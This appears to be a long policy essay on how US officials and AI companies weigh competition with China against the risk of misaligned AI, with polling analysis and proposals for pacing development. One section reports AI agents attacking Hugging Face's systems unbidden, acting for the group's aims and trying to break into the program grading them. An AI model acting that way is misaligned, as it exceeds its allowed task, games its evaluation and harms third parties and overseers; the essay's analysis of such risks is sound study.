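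Over the autumn, Trump stopped denying the danger and started making his response to it depend on China. Two weeks after the hoax post, he signed the White House accord, in which companies promised to monitor whether their models are aligned. Reuters reported that in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. He did not estimate in any of these remarks how likely people are to lose control of AI.

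### Ranking it below a Chinese victory

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI before he wrote *Situational Awareness*, takes the risk of misalignment seriously. He wrote that "things could very easily go off the rails" if AI began to improve itself quickly, and that failure "could easily be catastrophic". But he was also "incredibly bullish" about finding technical solutions. His case for racing therefore depends on his judgment that researchers can solve misalignment if they have a few months' lead to work on it. Evidence that the problem is much harder than he thought would weaken his case.

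Dario Amodei has for years taken seriously both the danger of misaligned AI and the danger from foreign rivals. In July 2023 he warned Congress of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security from AI. According to Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he also said that an American pause would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that he and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both think a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI first. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that outside testers examine every model above a certain size for the risk of loss of control and three other dangers, and that the government have the power to block any model that failed.

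In November he rejected a pause because of authoritarian rivals, but also because he believes that companies can build AI safely. He said that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". By his account, then, Anthropic would stop in that case even if China continued.

That is a real condition, but it is easy to satisfy, because someone can believe that safe AI is possible and still think AI companies will probably fail to build it. Anthropic would also judge whether its own condition had failed, with a great deal of money depending on the answer. A stricter condition would include a test result, or a probability of catastrophe, at which the company would stop.

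Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a similar, less detailed ranking when he said that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. Unlike many advocates of speed, he compared the two dangers, but he gave no argument for his conclusion.

### Speaking only of competition

Most examples of people who mention only the race come from congressional testimony and speeches. Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that the country that could "most rapidly and effectively integrate new technology into war-fighting" would win. At a 2025 hearing on AI and electricity, Representative Gary Palmer said, "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence." When Senator Ted Cruz announced another hearing that year, he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style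 regulations".

The race came up even in Senate hearings on oversight. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the "Oversight of AI" hearings in 2023 and 2024, identifies "AI nationalism" as one of their themes, meaning the belief that American companies are doing necessary work that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. To someone who believes this, asking whether a company's product is safe can sound like doubting that America is good.

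Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the administration's talks with China on AI, spoke in similar terms for most of 2026. In the spring he wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. In June he told the Economic Club of New York that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us" (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). The spring remark equated safety with American leadership, which leaves out the possibility that an American system might be unsafe.

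However, silence about misalignment is poor evidence of what somebody thinks about it. Wang later co-wrote the warning, with Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. The investor Marc Andreessen sounds much like Wang on China but disagrees with him about misalignment. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen calls Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI", but he dismisses the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity as a category error.

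Some of the silence about misalignment is due to the audience. A witness before an armed services subcommittee will talk about war, and a politician with thirty seconds on television will use the argument that voters already understand, so we should look at what these people did when misalignment became the news in the summer of 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), nobody had told them to attack these targets, which were unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed. The agents also tried to break into the program grading their work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small.

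Amodei took the incident as a warning because the agents were already misaligned, pursuing aims nobody had given them, and had done little harm because their abilities were limited. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic and other companies had seen milder incidents of the same kind, so he asked every company to behave as if the attack had been its own.

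His other reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. If that continued unchecked, he wrote, progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

The attack is direct evidence that today's systems can be misaligned, but weaker evidence about superintelligence. Amodei's forecast assumes that agents will become more capable faster than researchers can make them better behaved. This is plausible if he is right about the speed of progress, so his two reasons support each other.

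His reasons also explain why he had opposed slowing down before. He wrote that models in 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little by studying them during a pause. He compared this to studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026, he thought, models had become informative enough that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger. The objection to a pause that he gave Congress in 2023 was different and concerned adversaries. He may have held both views all along, but the one about weak models doesn't depend on China.

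### Who joined, and how Washington answered

Altman agreed with Amodei on the day the essay appeared and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators access to its work. Elon Musk of xAI agreed too. The week before, OpenAI's chief scientist had said that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep growing its models at full speed, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI. The call to slow down came from the companies that build most of the models that are supposed to help the United States win.

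House Speaker Mike Johnson answered on CNN the next day. He opposed a moratorium because "China will overlap us" and said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", which he called a threat to every American. He said companies should take the lead in making AI safer. Amodei had not asked for a moratorium, and his essay says that pacing doesn't mean halting. Johnson replaced Amodei's proposal to go more slowly with a proposal to stop, which is easier to reject. He also replaced Amodei's concern that companies might lose control of their systems with a prediction about China.

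A few days before the essay, Bessent said at an event hosted by Breitbart, a conservative news site, that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won, and that nothing else would matter if it pulled away (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). On September 15 he told Congress that the United States needed more open-source models to compete with Chinese ones (Revell, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, 2026). More open-source models would help the United States compete, but they would also make AI harder to control, because a company can't withdraw a model once other people have downloaded it.

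In October, Bessent complained of "alarmism without solutions" among AI leaders. When an interviewer mentioned that executives wanted regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down." Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, also quotes him as saying, "We cannot lose our lead to the Chinese." Sacks had said much the same to Altman and Amodei in September. "I don't see what you see in the lab," he wrote. He said he supported their decision if their unreleased models were frightening enough, and told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

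These answers are hard to reconcile with the China argument. If slowing down would hand the lead to China, it would do so whether the companies chose it or Congress ordered it. Officials who thought nothing else would matter after a Chinese victory should have urged Anthropic and OpenAI to keep going. Instead, Bessent and Sacks told the companies to go ahead and slow down, and Johnson wanted to leave safety to the companies. All three consistently opposed a government rule.

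They could reply that a company can reverse its own decision in a day, while a bad law might last for years, and that if one company slows down alone, its American rivals won't. They may also have doubted that the executives were sincere. These are reasonable objections to regulation, but none depends much on China.

Sacks also suggested that the executives had a selfish motive, since they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. They may have had that motive, but a company has that exposure only if its products might enable such an attack, so Sacks was partly conceding their warning.

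### Who changed position

Altman's position changed the most. In 2017, he told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2025, he asked the Senate for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". In September 2026, he wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asked the government for help with international coordination. He had already recognized the danger by 2023, when he signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, but only later put it ahead of competition in deciding how fast to develop AI.

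Amodei changed his mind about speed, but he still wants tighter chip controls on China and still thinks authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first.

Bessent partly changed his position. He discussed rogue AI agents with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in September, and by October the United States planned to propose a system for the two countries to warn each other of serious AI incidents. International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) reports that he accepted the need to "prepare for every occasion". In November he described a dialogue in which the two governments would exchange methods of testing models before release. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). By then he was treating loss of control as a danger that the two countries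 share, which is hard to reconcile with his spring remark that the real threat to safety was foreign leadership.

Johnson repeated his position to reporters two days after the CNN interview. When Trump called Jensen Huang during a podcast, Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, agreed with him that there was too much alarmism.

The people who changed their positions most in September worked at the companies whose unreleased models worried them. Evidence could explain the shift, and Sacks admitted that he couldn't see what they saw. The companies may also have wanted protection from lawsuits or from each other, but those motives fit badly with the delays that Anthropic and OpenAI later reported, which lost them time against competitors.

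The government's conduct was less consistent than its speeches. Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group's analysis, describes the administration as wavering between fear of the technology and the desire to win a race. In early June, Trump issued an executive order that asked companies to show the government their new models up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners, and promised that this would not become a licensing system. Ten days later, the government imposed export controls that barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality as they logged in, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on June 30. The government's firmest action against an AI model therefore restricted access by citizenship, which might stop a foreign spy or hacker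 but wouldn't help if the model itself were out of control.

### How a policy choice becomes a question of survival

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, explains why the China argument is so hard to answer in American politics. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win at AI. On most questions about AI, such as who should test models or whether states may pass their own laws, reasonable people could choose among several policies. Once a speaker describes AI leadership as a matter of national security, the country's survival seems to depend on the choice. The lenient policy then looks like the only patriotic one, and anyone who prefers a stricter policy has to answer the charge that they want their country to lose.

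In 2025, for example, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing to China. OpenAI had argued that state rules could weaken the country's competitiveness and security. Whether fifty sets of state rules are worse than one federal set is an ordinary question about federalism, with good arguments on each side, but opponents of the ban had to argue about China first. The ban did not become law.

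Abiri finds a milder version in Beijing. Chinese leaders describe AI as a contest for the high ground, and China's July 2023 rules for generative AI dropped an earlier plan to license every service in advance. The rules kept security assessments and the requirement to respect "core socialist values". Chinese officials deliberate in private, so Abiri infers their reasons from published rules and speeches.

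Abiri accepts the aim of winning and asks whether deregulation would achieve it. Supporters of deregulation must assume that a lead lasts, that safety rules slow companies down a great deal, and that speed makes the country safer overall. Abiri disputes all three. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so speed brings little lasting advantage. Good rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty about what the law will require. Without rules, dangerous abilities spread sooner, first in cyberattacks and misinformation and later in help with biological weapons. In the long run, governments would be racing to build systems they couldn't control.

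The evidence on leads is the strongest part of Abiri's argument, but Abiri doesn't emphasize that if a lead disappears within months, a country that pauses also loses it within months. Fast copying makes victory less valuable, but it also makes a unilateral pause more damaging in the short run. The claim that rules help innovation depends largely on experience with environmental law, where companies knew far better what they were regulating. Abiri's argument is about safety rules for companies that keep building, so it supports a pause only indirectly.

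People who warn of extinction from misaligned AI also turn a policy choice into a question of survival, and they too can make doubters sound reckless. Some choices really are questions of survival, but Abiri describes how a speaker can win the argument without showing that the choice at hand is one of them.

### What the companies gained

Companies had been citing Chinese competition to answer critics long before anyone in Congress worried about misalignment. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors trace this history in a 2026 paper, *When the Chips Are Down*, and one of them, Yi-Ling Liu, retells it in Transformer. In 2018, senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg because a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned them that restrictions on American innovation would let Chinese competitors get ahead. His notes for the hearing included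 the same answer in case someone proposed breaking up Facebook.

Companies and investors put the argument about competition with China to more uses as AI improved. In 2024, California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 advice to the Trump administration mentions China more than 30 times and connects it to every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. Scale AI and the software company Palantir warned the Pentagon about China while competing for its contracts. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million.

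The argument about China works equally well against privacy law, antitrust law, copyright and safety testing, so it can't depend much on the facts about any of them. This is the best evidence that people often invoke China instead of making a judgment about AI. When Zuckerberg made the argument in 2018, he can't have been weighing misalignment against Chinese power, because nobody had asked him about misalignment.

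The history is weaker evidence of whether any particular speaker is sincere, and Liu allows that some advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns. Anthropic uses the rivalry to argue for chip controls and Nvidia uses it to argue against them, so the companies can't all have invented it to serve one agenda. President Biden's senior officials told reporters in private, where they had less to gain from saying it, that every decision on AI came back to China. Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses, is the foundation once called Open Philanthropy, which Liu names among the organizations that influenced Biden's policy.

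Amadori and colleagues quote another claim, that the race to artificial general intelligence is really "between predominantly US-headquartered companies". If so, talking about China also helps the companies justify their speed. A chief executive who admitted to hurrying because of another American company would invite the government to make both slow down, while one who cites competition with China can present the hurry as a public service.

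### Is it wrong to rank one danger above another?

People who favor racing can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that someone who fears a Chinese victory more than misalignment hasn't ignored misalignment. The two fears are compatible, though the Internet Governance Project finds it weird that so many powerful people want to believe in both the race and the danger of losing control. The fears call for opposite policies, so a person who has both must decide which matters more.

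As the earlier worked example shows, such a person could reasonably choose to race even if the chance of catastrophe were 20 percent. Rendall and colleagues write that any analysis that leaves out loss of control is "drastically incomplete". That is a fair criticism of Palmer's statement and of much of Bessent's, but it doesn't apply to Aschenbrenner, who included loss of control and reached a conclusion they dislike.

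A defender of racing could even leave misalignment out of the comparison by arguing that a Chinese system would be just as likely to escape control. But that is also a belief about misalignment, and they should state and justify it.

### Telling a ranking from a substitution

Substitution means using a belief about China, or about one's own government, to answer the question of whether people can control AI. A single quotation isn't enough to identify it, but several questions make it easier to detect.

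Someone who has weighed the danger of misaligned AI against the danger of falling behind a rival should be able to say roughly how likely misalignment would have to be to change their policy. If no finding about AI could change a policy, the policy doesn't rest on beliefs about AI. Hunter Ash, who supports racing, gives a clear threshold: he would stop if the chance of catastrophe were "well north of 50%". Amodei also meets this standard, with a looser promise to stop. Johnson named no level of danger at which Congress should act, and Trump named only the condition that China must not get far ahead.

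Bessent said that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, and then called the executives' warnings alarmism. Both statements could be true if AI will be enormously powerful and will also reliably obey whoever builds it. Anyone who believes this needs a good reason to expect AI to obey, especially after the attack on Hugging Face.

**Do the speaker's other choices fit their fear of China?** Trump cited China as a reason not to regulate AI, but he also approved the sale of H200 chips to Chinese companies. Scott Alexander found much the same inconsistency in Sacks. Anthropic is more consistent because it asks for tighter chip controls and has refused Chinese customers.

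Someone who thinks misaligned AI is a smaller danger than a foreign rival still has reason to take easy precautions against it. The American and Chinese governments can tell each other about accidents and share ways of testing models without slowing either country, so Bessent's dialogue with China counts in his favor. Alexander estimates that basic safety rules would shorten the US lead by a few days, which makes it harder to defend people who oppose even those rules because of China.

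The answers don't show what anyone privately believes, and a politician can fail all four tests just by speaking carelessly. Together, the answers suggest that Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Ash have made a considered ranking, right or wrong, while Johnson's public case relies mostly on substitution. Bessent relied on substitution in the spring but less by November. Trump is harder to place. He did give an opinion about misalignment when he called it a hoax, but the reason he gave was his confidence in himself.

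People who want a pause can fail similar tests. An advocate who is asked how to catch China cheating and responds by describing human extinction has answered a question about China with a belief about AI. Advocates should be able to say what evidence of Chinese cheating would make them give up the agreement, or how unlikely catastrophe would have to be for them to accept continued development.

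## Do voters accept the argument that China makes caution too costly?

In most surveys, Americans say they would rather be careful with AI than beat China, contrary to what officials often imply when they cite China to oppose AI rules. But support for caution weakens when it means a halt or would require an agreement with other countries.

### A choice between safety and innovation

Asking people whether they want AI to be safe reveals little, because hardly anyone objects to safety. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) instead used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. They surveyed 14,239 adults online in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

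Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either governments or technology companies would write the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally. Because these features were combined at random, Lundgren and Tallberg could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

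People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. That gap was about four times as large as the preference for government over company rules, or for international over national ones. Because both proposals had the same aim in about 43 percent of the pairs, the gap implies that about 60 percent of people chose safety when the aims differed.

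Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety. Chinese respondents also leaned toward safety, but so slightly that the result could be due to chance (p = 0.072). They were still among the strongest supporters of regulating AI in general.

### Does trust in the state drive these views?

Before the experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked people how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation". Those who saw AI as a risk to society agreed more, as did people who were older, better educated, richer or more knowledgeable about AI. Neither trust in government nor left-right ideology predicted support for regulation.

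This counts against the simplest version of the idea that trust in the state drives views on AI. If people relied on trust in their government rather than judging the technology, those with more trust should have had different views on regulation than those with less. Instead, support for regulation depended partly on how risky people thought AI was.

However, trust could have two opposing effects that cancel out. Someone who trusts the government may want it to write rules, but may also expect it to handle powerful AI well without them. Lundgren and Tallberg also didn't ask about a pause or a government-led project, and none of their proposals mentioned a rival. In the worked example above, trust in one's own state matters only relative to fear of the rival.

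American polls also suggest that people can want rules without trusting the government to write them well. Fox News found that 63 percent of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government to regulate AI properly, a share that had changed little since 2023. Trump recommends relying on the president, but only 11 percent of voters chose the president when Fox News asked in December 2025 who should oversee AI. Another 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent chose state governments and 24 percent chose Congress.

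### What happens when the pollster names China?

Several American pollsters have asked about the trade-off directly, but they describe the downside of caution differently. In a 2025 poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology, Gallup asked people to choose between keeping rules for safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Quinnipiac University similarly asked, in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

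Fox News has asked voters two versions of a question about AI policy. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a choice between a careful approach that managed the risks and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Five months later, voters chose between protecting the public interest and promoting innovation, and the question didn't mention China (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

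The polling firm Change Research stated the tradeoff most bluntly, asking voters whether they wanted stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety*).

| Poll | Date | Sample | Cost of caution, or benefit of speed | Prefer caution | Prefer speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, reported by Vigers and Lall | 2025 | U.S. adults | Slower development | 80% | 9% |
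| Fox News, reported by Balara | December 12–15, 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Staying ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| Change Research, reported by Swartz | April 3–7, 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Perhaps losing the lead to China | A majority | A minority |
| Fox News, reported by Balara | May 15–18, 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Less emphasis on innovation | 80% | 19% |
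| Quinnipiac University | Published September 30, 2026 | U.S. adults | Slower development | 86% | 9% |

The two Fox News polls suggest that naming China makes almost no difference. Support for speed was twice as high in them as in Gallup's poll, whether or not the question mentioned China. A likelier reason for the gap is that 11 percent of Gallup's respondents were unsure, while nearly everyone in the Fox News polls picked a side.

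But the two Fox News questions differed in other ways. The December version included beating China as a reason for speed, but not the claim that China would win if America was careful, so voters could choose care and still assume that the United States would stay ahead. Change Research's question ruled out that assumption, and most voters still chose stricter rules. Swartz doesn't give the size of that majority, so it may be well below 80 percent.

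Naming China may matter more to Republicans. In March 2025, Change Research asked 2,299 voters about stricter rules that might make American companies less competitive globally, and majorities in every party group favored them. A year later the firm named China in its question, and Swartz reports only that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. Either the mention of China reduced Republican support, or Republican opinion changed during the year.

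Democrats and Republicans give similar answers when pollsters don't mention China. Gallup found that 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans preferred to keep safety rules, and in Fox News' May poll 83 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans put the public interest first.

### Do voters care about beating China?

Voters accept the argument when they aren't asked what they would give up. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans. In it, 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high. RAND concluded that the public broadly agreed with the White House about the AI race.

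People can want the United States to lead in AI without accepting the argument that competition with China makes caution too risky. In a Gallup survey, 79 percent of respondents said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80 percent preferred safety rules to speed, so at least 59 percent must have held both views.

RAND also found that people who were more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership but were no more or less worried about a Chinese lead. It inferred that this worry comes from people's general view of China rather than from fears about AI. That fits the suspicion that people form their fear of a rival separately from their view of the technology, although familiarity with ChatGPT or self-driving cars doesn't show what someone thinks about misalignment.

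Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, found weaker enthusiasm for leading. American leadership was extremely or very important to 43 percent, somewhat important to 34 percent, and not too or not at all important to 22 percent. The party gap was much larger than on safety rules, with 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats calling leadership extremely or very important. The age gap was larger still, with 56 percent of people 65 and older and 26 percent of those under 30 giving those answers.

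Most Americans are also wrong or unsure about who is ahead in AI. American companies are, but in the Pew survey only 12 percent thought the United States was more advanced in developing AI, while 36 percent thought China was. Another 18 percent thought the two were about equal, and 33 percent weren't sure. The usual warning that rules would make America lose its lead can't mean much to people who think China is already ahead.

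Gallup's survey found overwhelming support for safety rules, even though more people thought the United States was falling behind (22 percent) than moving ahead (12 percent). The polls show little sign that people who think the country is falling behind want more speed, as might be expected from Roussel and colleagues' model, in which the country behind has the stronger reason to race.

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026, and asked them to rate the two aims separately. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly under half said the same of competing with China, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow,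 2026) adds that the parties agreed about human control but differed more on competition with other countries.

Sponsors can influence such results through the questions they choose. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports on a poll in which guardrails were more popular than leading China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, whose members include artists threatened by AI, published the poll in March 2026. Gallup's result is more convincing because its partner had good reason to hope that Americans would put winning first.

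### Has anyone tested the argument itself?

The clearest test would ask everyone the same question about AI safety rules but mention China to only a random half. No published experiment appears to have done this.

The closest evidence comes from *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a 2019 report by GovAI, a research center then at Oxford University. The researchers told all participants that the United States and China were starting an AI arms race, then randomly assigned some of them to read one of three short articles. In one, a senior National Security Council official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. In another, Elon Musk warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

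The official's article barely changed participants' opinions. Musk's article had the only sizable effect, a 27 percent drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. This suggests that "stay ahead of China" is a weaker message than the people who use it think. But all participants, including those who read no article, had already read about China in the introduction, so the official's article may only have repeated what the introduction implied. The questions also concerned military investment and cooperation, and participants answered them years before ChatGPT.

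GovAI found that respondents, on average, weakly agreed both that America should invest more in military AI and that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some of its advantages. Many didn't see a conflict between the two policies.

America's New Majority Project, an advocacy pollster, found a larger effect by July 2024. It asked people how fast America should develop AI, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, and then asked again. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19 to 33 percent. The poll had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from fear of China and how much from people noticing what the pollster was interested in. Two-thirds still didn't choose the fastest option after the prompt.

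### Rules are more popular than a pause

Support for caution falls as the proposed measures become more drastic. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent favored independent safety standards, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down, and 30 percent wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults on September 13–15, 2026, 48 percent wanted to pause development because AI was already "good enough", while 31 percent wanted to continue, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Among Harris voters, 58 percent supported a pause, compared with 44 percent of Trump voters.

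House Speaker Mike Johnson is closer to the public when he rejects a moratorium than when he tells Congress to leave safety to AI companies. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies.

A mutual pause would also require cooperation, and Americans are divided on it. In Fox News' May poll, 51 percent of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries and 49 percent wanted it to act independently. About 6 in 10 Democrats chose coordination, and about 6 in 10 Republicans chose independence. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones. America's New Majority Project found that 74 percent of Americans, including 66 percent of Democrats, didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement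 limiting AI.

Voters mostly reject the argument that competition with China is a reason to forgo AI safety rules, but many accept its premise that China would cheat. They can hold both views because safety rules for American companies don't depend on China keeping its promises.

### Why doesn't policy follow opinion?

Part of the reason is that broad support for rules doesn't show which rules to pass. Gallup didn't ask which ones people wanted to keep, and Fox News found voters split over who should write them. Companies have detailed views about each bill and pay people to argue for those views. The appeal to national survival that Abiri describes is also easier to make against a particular bill than against safety in general.

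Voters also haven't clearly rewarded either party for its position on AI. A New York Times/Siena poll in September 2026 gave Republicans a small edge on the issue (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put Democrats ahead by 42 to 29 percent. The AP-NORC poll had the parties nearly level, with 39 percent of adults trusting neither. Quinnipiac did find that 71 percent of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails, but those voters can still choose a candidate based on the cost of living. Politicians who oppose AI rules may therefore lose few votes over it.

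People with influence may also be less cautious than the rest of the public. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than others did. Officials mostly come from this group, though the respondents themselves don't make AI policy.

Voters are poorly informed about which country is ahead, so officials could argue that they know more than voters and that the public shouldn't decide how fast to go. But voters' most common mistake is to think that China is winning. That should make them more receptive to the China argument, yet most of them still want the rules.

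## Can AI development be slowed without trusting China?

Most American voters want safety rules for AI, and most doubt that China would keep a promise to limit it. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 share both views. Their supporters would slow AI development only as far as the American lead allows, sign only agreements they could verify, or threaten to sabotage any rival that sought dominance.

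### What the companies' employees asked for

On July 28, 2026, days after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signers wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody had the tools to slow the whole field at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

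The list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total passed 1,200 the next day, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), and later passed 1,300, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. The signers were only about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff and 3 percent of OpenAI's, so the list is better evidence about senior researchers than about the typical employee.

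The statement drew so many signers partly because it didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused the signers of "softpedaling". He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilization is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent, and that engineers with a similar disagreement about a bridge would close it immediately. Mowshowitz would also have liked stronger wording, but thought fewer people would have signed.

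The signers' request is hard to reject on the grounds that China would cheat. Anyone who refuses a pause for that reason should want better ways to catch cheating, since developing them doesn't commit anyone to a pause.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further in September and proposed slowing down in three steps, which need not come strictly in order. In the first, each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, mainly so that others can verify that it has slowed down. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside some banks.

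In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress. The companies would need the government's help, because competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Without an agreement, a company that slowed down could be overtaken by an American rival.

The third step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. In November Amodei described it as working with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Stan quotes, objected that Amodei was asking China to cooperate while trying to slow it down and widen the American lead.

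*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party until the third step of the plan succeeds. Bauschard asks what kind of lead Amodei means, since one country could have the best models while the other had more robots, factories and drones. A very large American lead might also tempt Beijing to act against Taiwan or the American companies before it lost the chance.

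Bauschard also accuses Amodei of inconsistency for warning that AI might escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would obey Beijing. The charge is only partly fair. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would run alignment risks too, and treats military domination as the danger if they avoided them. His assumption that American companies are "carefully preventing" those risks is weaker.

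Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it. A leading company has an interest in rules that preserve its lead. Amodei has responded by asking for a law and letting evaluators in before one exists. That helps, but a company can still end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes expensive.

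*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) criticizes an earlier version of the second step, from Amodei's June essay. Ryan argues that people who want to verify safety need access to the places where the risks are, including countries they distrust. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors were useful because rivals joined. Ryan admits that inspection is sometimes too hard to agree on, as in 2001, when the United States rejected a plan to add it to the Biological Weapons Convention. But he has a good argument against leaving China out because of distrust, since an agreement without China gives nobody the right to inspect a Chinese data center.

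### Amodei's condition for a pause

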